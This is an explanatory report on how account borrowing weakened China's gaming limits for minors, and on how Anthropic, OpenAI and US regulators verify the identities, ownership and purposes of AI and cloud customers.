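Many children borrowed an adult's identity to get round the limits, but many others didn't, so the limits could still reduce the total time minors spent playing. By Tencent's count, minors' time on its games fell by more than 90% within a year. Researchers who asked children how long they played found much smaller falls, of 18% in one study and 28% in another. Most of this section is about why Tencent's figure is so much larger than the researchers' figures.

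### What the industry and the official surveys reported

In November 2022, the game industry's association, an industry research institute and 伽马数据 declared the problem of minors' game addiction "basically solved". *Over 70% of Chinese Minors Play Games for Less Than 3 Hours* (Li, 2022) reports that they relied on interviews with families and thousands of questionnaires. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* quotes their main finding, that 75.49% of minors played for less than three hours a week or not at all, up from 67.76% in 2021.

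About two-thirds of minors were therefore already under three hours before the 2022 improvement. The group above three hours then shrank from about 32% of minors to about 25%. That is a real change if the answers were honest, but the problem was still far from solved. The group was back at 29% in 2025, so if the yearly samples are comparable, more than half of the improvement had been lost by then. Banyuetan points out that the share under three hours has nevertheless stayed above 70% for four years.

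Tencent's figures show a much larger drop. TechNode's *Tencent's overseas gaming revenue helps lead Q3 recovery* (2022) reported that minors spent 92% less time on the company's games in July 2022 than in July 2021, and that they accounted for 0.7% of the total time spent on those games in China.

The official national surveys are less useful here because their headline figures measure how many minors play, not how long they play. The figures show no sign that the limits made children stop playing altogether. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites official data showing that 53.2% of minors played mobile games in 2021. Wang gives 62.8% from the fifth national survey, for which CNNIC, the state's internet information centre, and the Communist Youth League collected answers from 31,688 minors in 2022. In the sixth survey, published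 in November 2024, 65.6% of minors played games, according to 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026), though that figure may include computer games.

The research firm Niko Partners reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players. It estimated that the number of young players in China had fallen by about a third, from 122 million to 83 million (Carter, 2022). The firm may define a player more strictly than the official surveys do, since the two sets of results are otherwise hard to reconcile.

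### How hours disappear from the count

When a child switches from a minor's account to a grandmother's, Tencent counts the child's hours as an adult's play instead of a minor's.

In a hypothetical example, 100 children each play ten hours a week on their own accounts before a strict limit takes effect. Fifty of them then cut down to two hours a week on their own accounts, while the other fifty switch to a parent's account and keep playing ten hours.

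| Children's playing time (invented figures, hours a week) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On accounts labelled as minors' | 1,000 | 100 | −90% |
| On parents' accounts | 0 | 500 | |
| Real total | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |

The company could truthfully report a 90% fall even though the children are playing only 40% less and half of them haven't changed their habits.

In this simple case, the real fall in playing time equals the recorded fall minus the share of the original hours that moved to adults' accounts. The difference between the recorded and real falls is larger if some children were already borrowing accounts before the new limit. If another fifty children were already playing ten hours a week on their parents' accounts and carried on as before, the real total would fall from 1,500 hours to 1,100, or 27%, while the company would still record a 90% fall. This matters for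 Tencent's figure because children already had a reason to borrow accounts under the 2019 limits.

The new cap alone can't explain a 92% fall. The 2019 rules allowed a minor up to 46.5 hours on one platform in July 2021, at 1.5 hours a day. The current rules allowed 15 hours in July 2022, or 68% less. If Tencent enforced both caps on minors' accounts, and children cut back only as much as the new cap required, the recorded total could not have fallen by more than 68%. The rest of the drop must have come from children who used less than their new allowance or stopped using their own accounts. Some presumably had homework at 8 p.m. or lost interest, and others presumably moved to an adult's account, but Tencent's count of minors' hours would be the same either way.

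Tencent's figures for adults don't show whether children kept playing on borrowed accounts. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Six Months* (2022) reported that adults spent more time than a year earlier on each of its two most-played games, Honour of Kings and Peacekeeper Elite. The Block's *Tencent international gaming revenue increases while domestic earnings fall* reported double-digit growth in the number of adults playing each day in the following quarter. Children using borrowed accounts would raise both figures, but so would an increase in play among real adults.

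Any shift of minors' play to adults' accounts would also be too small to pick out. If minors' 0.7% of playing time in July 2022 was left after a 92% fall, their hours in July 2021 were equal to about 9% of the July 2022 total. If half of those hours had moved to adults' accounts, they would have made up only about 4% of the adult time Tencent recorded.

### Play records from before and after the 2019 limits

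Measuring play on all accounts together avoids the labelling problem, because a child's hours stay in the total when the child switches accounts. Zendle, Flick and colleagues did this for the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023). They obtained anonymous play records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games and track how people play them. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in mainland China in the 11 weeks on either side of 1 November 2019, when the limits took effect. They come from more than a million games and about 2.5 billion player profiles. China has fewer people than that, so many players must have had more than one profile.

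The researchers classed a week's play on a profile as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days. Heavy play has no agreed definition, and they took this one from earlier work based partly on clinicians' views. Before downloading the data, they committed to treating only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play as practically important.

Zendle and colleagues found no fall in playing time after the limits began. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in the weeks before the limits and 0.88% in the weeks after, so the odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high. Average play per profile rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. In a second test, the researchers followed 10,000 profiles that had been active in all 22 weeks, so that a change in who was playing couldn't distort the result. After allowing for a gradual decline over time, the odds of heavy play were 1.25 times as high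 once the limits applied.

The increase in heavy play in China looks like ordinary fluctuation rather than a sign that the limits backfired, because heavy play rose by more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden, which had no such rule. The number of new installations fell slightly, which is evidence against the idea that children were opening extra accounts in large numbers. Children could still have been borrowing accounts, because a child who uses a parent's existing account doesn't need a new one.

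Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work, either because minors used adults' accounts or because many small companies ignored the rules. But they had no data on players' ages, which weakens the test more than their conclusion suggests. They cite Tencent's figure that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's games, halving minors' playing time would have lowered the overall average by about 3%. The average instead rose by 7%, presumably for other reasons. Comparisons between individual weeks before and after the limits gave odds ratios from 0.61 to 1.68.

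The twofold threshold was even harder to reach. If the limits had stopped every minor from playing heavily, the odds of heavy play would still have halved only if minors had made up about half of all heavy players. So the study is good evidence against a large fall in heavy play among players of these games overall, but it could easily have missed a large fall among minors.

Unity's data also come mainly from small companies' mobile games, and nobody has published what share of the Chinese market uses its software. Tencent had the money to check ages and strong political reasons to do so, but a small developer in 2019 had neither, and the state's verification system did not yet exist. Zendle and colleagues cautiously suggest that heavy players may even have moved from large companies' games to those of small companies.

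At a reviewer's request, the researchers repeated the analysis for the period around September 2021, when the current limits on hours took effect. The share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. This check was not part of the original plan, and the same objections apply to it.

### What minors said after the 2021 limits

Later researchers have mostly asked young people directly how much they play. Their answers can include hours played on a grandmother's account, which playtime records would label as an adult's, but only if the children are honest about breaking a rule.

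Wang made the most careful comparison, using a national household survey from 2020 and 2022. Wang subtracted the change in gaming among 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the limits did not cover, from the change among 16- and 17-year-olds, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out. Relative to the older group, the share of high-school students who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points from 58%, and the share who played every day fell by 8 to 9 points from 24%, though the evidence for the second fall is weaker. When Wang included young people who weren't in high school, the changes in gaming were small and could have been due to chance.

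The survey recorded how long people spent online, but not how long they spent on games. High-school students' time online fell by about 56 minutes a day, or 21%. That drop seems too large for the game limits alone to explain, though Wang treats it as a sign of high compliance. If only 58% of students played games, each of them would have had to give up more than an hour and a half a day to lower the average by that much, and the 2019 rules had allowed only an hour and a half. Both surveys took place during the pandemic, which may have affected school students and young adults differently. The survey also had no questions about games before 2020, so Wang couldn't check whether the two groups' habits were already diverging.

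Time online fell by about 89 minutes a day in households of four people or fewer. The fall in larger households was smaller and not statistically significant. Wang suggests that children in small families may have fewer relatives whose accounts they can borrow, or that their parents may supervise them more closely. The first explanation fits the surveys of borrowing, but the second could also explain this result.

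Two other studies measured hours of play, but neither had a comparison group. Yang and colleagues followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Those who scored above the cut-off for smartphone addiction at the start reduced their phone gaming from 3.52 to 2.63 hours a week, and the others from 2.71 to 2.36. Across both groups, gaming time fell by about 18%. Some of the fall in the first group would probably have happened anyway, because people chosen for an unusually high score tend to score closer to the average the next time.

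Zhou and colleagues surveyed heavy players in late 2021, and 84.7% said they had complied with the new limits. Xiao (2025), who is also one of Zendle's co-authors, objected in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time* that the 2019 limits had already applied to these children. Xiao argued that anyone playing for two hours a day before September 2021 was therefore already breaking the rules, so the sample was a poor guide to ordinary players. The objection is mostly right, although a child could have reached two hours lawfully by using two companies' platforms or by playing offline. It also makes the result more surprising. If most of these children had been evading the old limits, either the new limits stopped a large majority of practised evaders or many of the children didn't tell the truth.

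Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) replied in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* with results for all 2,715 children who had answered. The children's average age was just under 11, and 93.6% said they complied. Their average playing time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, or 28%.

Those two results are hard to reconcile. At 44 minutes a day, the average child was still playing about five hours a week, though the limit allows three. Zhou and colleagues say the reported time may include offline games, which the limits don't cover, and that may explain the difference. If it doesn't, more children were breaking the limit than reported doing so.

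### Casual and determined players

The limits probably reduce casual players' gaming mainly by making it inconvenient. Someone who has to wait until Friday evening or ask a parent for help may find something else to do on the same phone. Among the heavy players in Zhou and colleagues' first study, 59% said they watched short videos when a game was unavailable, and 23% said they played other games that had no limits. By 2025, according to industry figures in Banyuetan, games took up less than a fifth of the time minors spent on online entertainment.

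A reasonable estimate from the surveys is that casual play fell by between a fifth and a third. The 18% and 28% averages include children who kept playing on adults' accounts, so play probably fell somewhat more among the rest. But children may have understated their play once it was forbidden, and some of the fall may have had other causes. Tencent's 92% figure is not a good guide to either group.

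Much less is known about the heaviest players, who worried the government most. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the children who evaded the limits tended to be heavier players. They had previously played for an average of 265 minutes a day, compared with 211 for the whole sample. The researchers didn't report how long these children played afterwards.

On their figures, total play in the sample would have fallen by about 70% if the 15% who admitted evasion had kept playing as much as before and everyone else had cut down to three hours a week. The evaders would then have accounted for roughly two-thirds of the remaining hours. The real fall was probably smaller, since some children are likely to have hidden their evasion.

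The state's verification system holds log-on and log-off records that could help show whether the limits reduced playing time. Researchers could follow families in which a child turns 18 and the limits stop applying. If play on the child's own account jumps that week while play on a parent's or grandparent's account drops, the drop is a fair measure of how much the child had been playing on the relative's account. Researchers would need permission from families and the state to link relatives' records, which may be hard to get.

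In a smaller study, researchers could install software on volunteer families' phones to record all play, regardless of whose name is on the account. They would still have to ask who was holding the phone. Zendle and colleagues call for a similar approach that would let independent researchers combine companies' play records with players' ages and survey answers without learning who the players are.

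## How AI companies verify their customers

Chinese game companies have to identify every player, whereas AI companies ask only some of their customers for an identity document. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both ask for more evidence when a customer wants access to capabilities that could do more harm. For business customers, most of that evidence concerns the company and the person who applied on its behalf. The employees who use the model may never show the AI company any proof of identity.

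### When Anthropic and OpenAI ask for a document

Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital identity cards. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for instance when it reviews an appeal, but keeps no copies of its own.

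Anthropic's new privacy policy, which covers identity checks, took effect in July 2026. Before then, company spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The check would let those users appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. Techzine reported that the new policy covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions.

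Anthropic gives users broader reasons for identity checks than those Aciman gives. In November, some people who had paid for a year or longer reported new requests for verification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) adds that access from an unsupported country or unauthorised resale can lead to a check. By 12 November, Anthropic had published no totals for checks or account closures, so outsiders can't tell how small the subset of users checked is.

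Users who pass the check can still lose their accounts. One user reported that Anthropic approved their account on 31 October, then reviewed it again and closed it on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, but these outcomes may all be consistent with its rules, which depend on where a person is and whom they work for, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). A passport shows citizenship, which may give Anthropic a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show where its holder lives.

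OpenAI started earlier, in April 2025, with organisations that use its API. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes an identity check and a business check, and a product may require either or both. The identity check is much like Anthropic's. For the business check, a customer supplies its legal name, address and a description of its activities. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. It may compare these details with official registers and screen the customer for other risks.

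OpenAI uses its customer verification check mainly to decide who gets additional access. Customers who fail keep their existing access. Even after passing, a customer may need a separate review for a particular model, and approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

Each person can complete OpenAI's identity check for only one account or organisation. When OpenAI announced the check, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted a similar limit and suggested that tying each developer to one organisation would help OpenAI vet organisations. The limit also makes it harder to collect verified accounts in bulk.

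### Checking a company instead of a person

Because a business has no face to compare with a photograph, an AI company confirms that the business exists in official records and that a real person is entitled to speak for it. In NIST's terms, the AI company validates the business's details but verifies only the representative. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, as well as the representative's identity document and possibly a selfie.

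The customer's own administrator usually gives everyone else access, so a business with 5,000 employees could have only one person whose face has been checked against a document. Soon after OpenAI's scheme began, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations, not individual users. The analyst contrasted it with Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and connects that access to Entra ID, a system companies use to manage employee logins.

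An access management system lets an employer choose which employees may use a model and remove their access when they leave, but the AI company still has to trust the employer to run the system properly.

Neither check shows what the customer intends to do. A registration number can show that a security company exists, but not whether its staff will test a client's network with permission or break into somebody else's. To address this, Anthropic and OpenAI ask about purpose as well as identity in their programmes for cybersecurity work.

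### Stricter checks for cybersecurity work

A request to find a flaw in a program and prove that an attacker could exploit it can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a criminal. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore block much of this work by default and remove some of the blocks for customers they have vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two levels.

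| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
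| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security assessments and controlled research on flaws |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a two-day target for decisions on Defense Access, which leaves little time for deep investigation. Applicants verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also declare that their accounts have certain protections.

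Anthropic's Red Team Access requires a track record. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

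These demands would make it hard to reach the higher tiers through a newly created shell company. They help less against a dishonest employee at a genuine firm, because the firm's accreditation and past work would be real. To reduce that risk, Anthropic asks firms to declare that they run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use. It also allows at most 75 users in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier, including administrators, and all of them must come from the team named in the application. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it reduces the number of users.

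Members must also let Anthropic retain data from their use so that it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. Anthropic can then compare a customer's actual use with what the customer promised, which gives it some evidence of purpose that it can't get from an application.

An honest company with perfect documents could still be refused on other grounds. The October 2026 text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that a customer's capabilities could end up elsewhere and that somebody could compel the customer to give access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

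OpenAI requires individual members to pass an identity check, have a paid plan and use a physical security key each time they log in. The key is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a deadline of 1 September 2026 for existing members, but OpenAI now gives 1 October. A stolen password is of little use without the key. Lending an account also becomes less convenient, because the holder has to hand over the key or be there to log in.

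If a member removes these protections, OpenAI can withdraw access and require a new identity check. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual members of Daybreak Blue and asked people to apply again. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to stop all misuse and relies on them alongside its other safeguards.

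OpenAI says its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for users approved for Daybreak Blue, and that only Daybreak Red reduces them. So even an individual who passes every check open to individuals normally can't get OpenAI's strongest general models with fewer restrictions on security work.

Both companies also restrict what a member can pass on to others. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak access or build it into a service for outsiders. Anthropic will consider a service in which a member's own staff use Claude and give the client only the finished work, such as a report. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers type their own instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious person with direct access can try to steer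 the model towards an attack, but someone who receives only a patch has far less opportunity to do that. Anthropic therefore needs to know less about a client who receives only finished work.

### Claude on other companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their cloud services, and a customer there may have no Anthropic account. To join the Cyber Verification Program, the customer has to create one and link it to its cloud account by entering the cloud account's identifier and completing a step that only someone with administrative rights there can carry out. The customer must do this before it can apply and go through Anthropic's own check. The link shows that the applicant controls the cloud account, but does not identify the applicant or the employees who will use the account.

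The remaining conditions vary by platform. On one of Google's services, the customer must accept a safety addendum for each project and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Microsoft's customers must set up a Claude model before they can link their subscription. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, but Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet allow this. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

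Anthropic itself decides who can use its riskiest capabilities, even when another company runs the service and bills the customer. IT Brew mentions administrator controls for Google's own Gemini app. These help a customer manage its employees, as Microsoft's login system does, and are separate from any check Google makes on the customer.

### Why ownership is harder to check than identity

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars companies from using its products, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic doesn't offer those products. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad can't easily resist. It also worried that these companies would use Claude for distillation,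 which means training one model on another's outputs. A commentator quoted by TRT World called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

Anthropic restated the rule in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the rule as excluding companies incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and companies controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Employees of a company registered in such a region can't use Claude either, even if they work elsewhere. Several Russian outlets reported this as a new ban, but Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found them identical.

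A company's ownership is harder to establish than a person's name or age. A passport identifies one person, whose date of birth doesn't change. A company can have several layers of owners in different countries, and any of them can sell their shares the day after a check. Anthropic's business check doesn't ask for a list of shareholders. A reviewer could use the company's registration number to look for one, but the search may end at a parent company in a country whose register contains little information about owners.

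Even complete information may not settle the matter. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. If Anthropic multiplies the two stakes, the Chinese company's indirect share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which is under the threshold. But the Chinese company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the German firm's other owners, so the ban on control would probably cover this case. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for indirect ownership, though, and control can rest on contracts or voting rights that don't appear in the percentages.

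OODA Loop, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese financial technology company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to Ant's Singapore entity. If such an entity applied in its own name, its registration, address and representative's passport would all be genuine, so a reviewer would have to notice who controlled it.

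The rule on employees has a similar weakness. Someone who works abroad for a Russian company can pass an identity check with a genuine document, because neither the document nor the selfie shows who employs them.

Anthropic enforces the rule both at sign-up and afterwards. In July 2026, it told the press that it used continuous detection and worked with its partners to find and ban accounts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. It also uses identity checks, which Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes as the latest in a series of steps to keep people in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

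### From an employee to the model

An insurance company with a verified account might build a tool that summarises long claims. A claims handler logs in to the tool with her work account, so her employer knows who she is. Her browser sends her request to the company's server, which adds the company's secret key and forwards the request to Anthropic. Anthropic checks that the key is valid, runs the model, charges the company's account and returns the summary to the server.

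Once the server has attached the key, Anthropic can see the key but not who made the request. The company may have the claims handler's name in its records, but the request doesn't include it unless somebody adds it. The request could look identical if a colleague were sitting at her desk, or if the tool were open to people outside the company.

Ordinary security practice creates this gap. Anthropic's *Authentication* advises developers to keep keys on their own servers, because any visitor to a web page can read a key in its code. The server therefore has to make the request on the user's behalf.

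How much Anthropic learns depends partly on the kind of key:

- A personal key acts as one named member of the organisation and stops working when that person leaves.
- A service account key acts as a piece of software, such as the claims tool.
- An older type, the workspace key, acts as no one, and can go on working after the employee who created it has left.

Anthropic recommends the first two for new work. Even a personal key identifies only its owner, and Anthropic warns that if colleagues share one, all their requests appear to come from the same person.

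Newer methods replace the long-lived key but still don't identify the person behind a request. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a system in which a company's software proves its identity through a service such as Amazon's or Google's cloud and receives a credential that soon expires, so a thief who copies it can't use it for long. The log records every request under the software's service account, so it would show that a claims tool had called Claude, but not which claims handler was using it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require organisations with Defense Access to stop using API keys, and it recommends that they move to this system.

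Whether OpenAI can identify an individual employee can depend on how she signs in. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user who signs in with a ChatGPT account gets the Daybreak access approved for that user, while one who signs in with an API key gets whatever access OpenAI has approved for the key's project.

The employer may not know everyone who is using the models either. Anthropic suspended two of its models because of a US government directive against foreign access, and in June 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows were using those models through the API. A company that has to search for these tools probably doesn't have a ready list of the people who use them.

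Anthropic's rules cover more people than its identity checks do. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who submits an input, including people who use another company's product built on Claude. Anthropic can threaten to cut these users off, but often it can act only against the business whose API key they used.

OpenAI lets a customer attach a label to each of its users so that OpenAI can tell them apart without learning their names, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026). Without labels, a thousand people using one key look like a single caller, and if one of them abuses the model, OpenAI can only act against the key, which affects everyone using it. With labels, OpenAI can single out one user. This is only a partial remedy because it relies on the customer to assign labels honestly. A customer that wanted to hide its users could give them all the same label, or give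 one person many.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required intermediaries to get its approval before they give other people direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The insurance company could run its claims tool without asking OpenAI, but a business that passed its customers' requests straight to the model would need approval. Approved intermediaries must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, so they take on part of the job of knowing the user.

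## Government rules on who may use AI models and cloud computing

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves which customers to check. Governments may also want to control access to the computing power that customers rent to train models, or to models that others have trained. Most proposals so far concern computing power. In June 2026, however, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two trained models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

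A customer training a very large model is much easier to identify. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost $50 million to train, and they expected few customers to work on that scale, so a cloud provider can investigate each one. Fable 5, by contrast, had been released to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Borrowing is also harder for a large training run. A parent risks little by lending a child an identity card, but a company that fronts for another developer has to sign a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

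### Checks on customers who train the largest models

Egan and Heim want the US government to require KYC from companies that rent out computing power, but only for customers above a threshold. They would define the threshold as a total number of calculations. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the total without seeing a customer's code or data:

total calculations ≈ number of chips × hours × calculations per chip per hour

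Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4. The government would lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing, and could raise it if society became better at managing the risks. Because customers often add to their orders, providers would track each customer's running total and complete the checks before it reached the threshold.

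The provider would collect a company's registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also need the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every person who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. These requirements go well beyond Anthropic's business check. In the earlier example, a Chinese company indirectly owned 36% of a German software firm, so anyone who owned all of the Chinese company would have to be listed in the German firm's application.

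Customers would also describe what they planned to do and identify anyone they sublet the computing to. The provider would look for signs that the description was wrong, such as a customer who had promised only to run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one. It would report some customers to the government, including companies on US sanctions lists, those with strong links to a country of concern, and those whose funding was unclear.

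Developers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a project among several providers. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers split theirs into smaller ones, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. Splitting the training of a large model is possible but may be inefficient, because training usually depends on fast connections between the chips. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers who might be doing this, though they warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

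Banking also shows that such duties do little without enforcement. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Compliance has since become expensive. By one estimate, fighting financial crime cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for cloud companies because the threshold would exclude nearly all their customers.

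Egan and Heim developed the idea further with other researchers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which is more explicit about the idea's limits. The paper concludes that providers can probably distinguish training a model from the everyday running of it and measure how much computing each uses. They can't check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Customers may also be able to disguise one kind of work as another.

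Some of the most advanced developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partnership with a company that does, so they don't rent computing from an independent company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, although a company has less reason to be strict when checking its own projects than when checking an outside customer's. They also thought the scheme would depend on other countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. At the time, the US, China, the EU and the UK were all trying to impose new reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers, but Heim and colleagues thought governments still lacked good ways to detect violations.

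The proposal leaves out services that offer ready-made models, including most of what people buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. A person who uses a borrowed account to ask Claude questions would therefore never come near the threshold.

### The US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The US government first considered identity checks for cloud customers because of hacking. Foreign hackers rent servers from American companies, use them for attacks and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers who may not know their customers' identities. An executive order in January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, required it to propose rules covering foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

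The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, combined the two orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. It would probably not have applied to ordinary API customers, because they can only send questions to another company's model.

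A provider would have to obtain the following from every foreign customer, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024):

- name, address and the places from which the customer would use the service
- for companies, the people who own at least 25% or have substantial control
- the means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times

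The provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, the same standard that applies to US banks. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. The log of internet addresses is the most relevant to borrowed accounts because it could show someone using an account from an unexpected place.

But the rule would exempt accounts whose holder and owners were all American. Providers would have to take reasonable care to check claims of being American, which might catch someone who lied. These checks would do much less to stop a real American company from opening an account and letting a foreign hacker use it, because the company's details would be genuine and the account would be exempt.

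Foreign resellers would have to run their own identity checks, and the American provider would have to make sure they did. If the Commerce Department asked for a reseller's written procedures, the provider would have ten days to produce them. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix problems would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal left the technical definition of such models to later rules.

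The department was willing to exempt providers from the identity checks, though not from the reports on AI training, if they had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. A provider could then rely on what an account was doing instead of who had opened it. The exemption also responded to complaints about cost. When the department first asked for comments in 2021, some people predicted that capable hackers would avoid the checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, later called KYC requirements burdensome and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale.

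The proposal has not become binding. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The basis for checks aimed at hackers is stronger because the president renewed the national emergency on malicious cyber activity in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

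Some customer checks have nevertheless reached the industry through individual chip deals. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made such checks a condition of importing large numbers of advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule but has imposed many of the same requirements on particular countries and in particular cases, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

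### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country's data centre. This is possible because the Bureau of Industry and Security has long treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rented chips could add at least 60% to China's computing power in 2026.

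On 12 January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, according to CM Trade Law (2026). The Senate was still considering it in June, when *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for combining such controls with know-your-customer requirements for cloud companies.

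The Bureau of Industry and Security acted under its existing powers in November. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has settled the final text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

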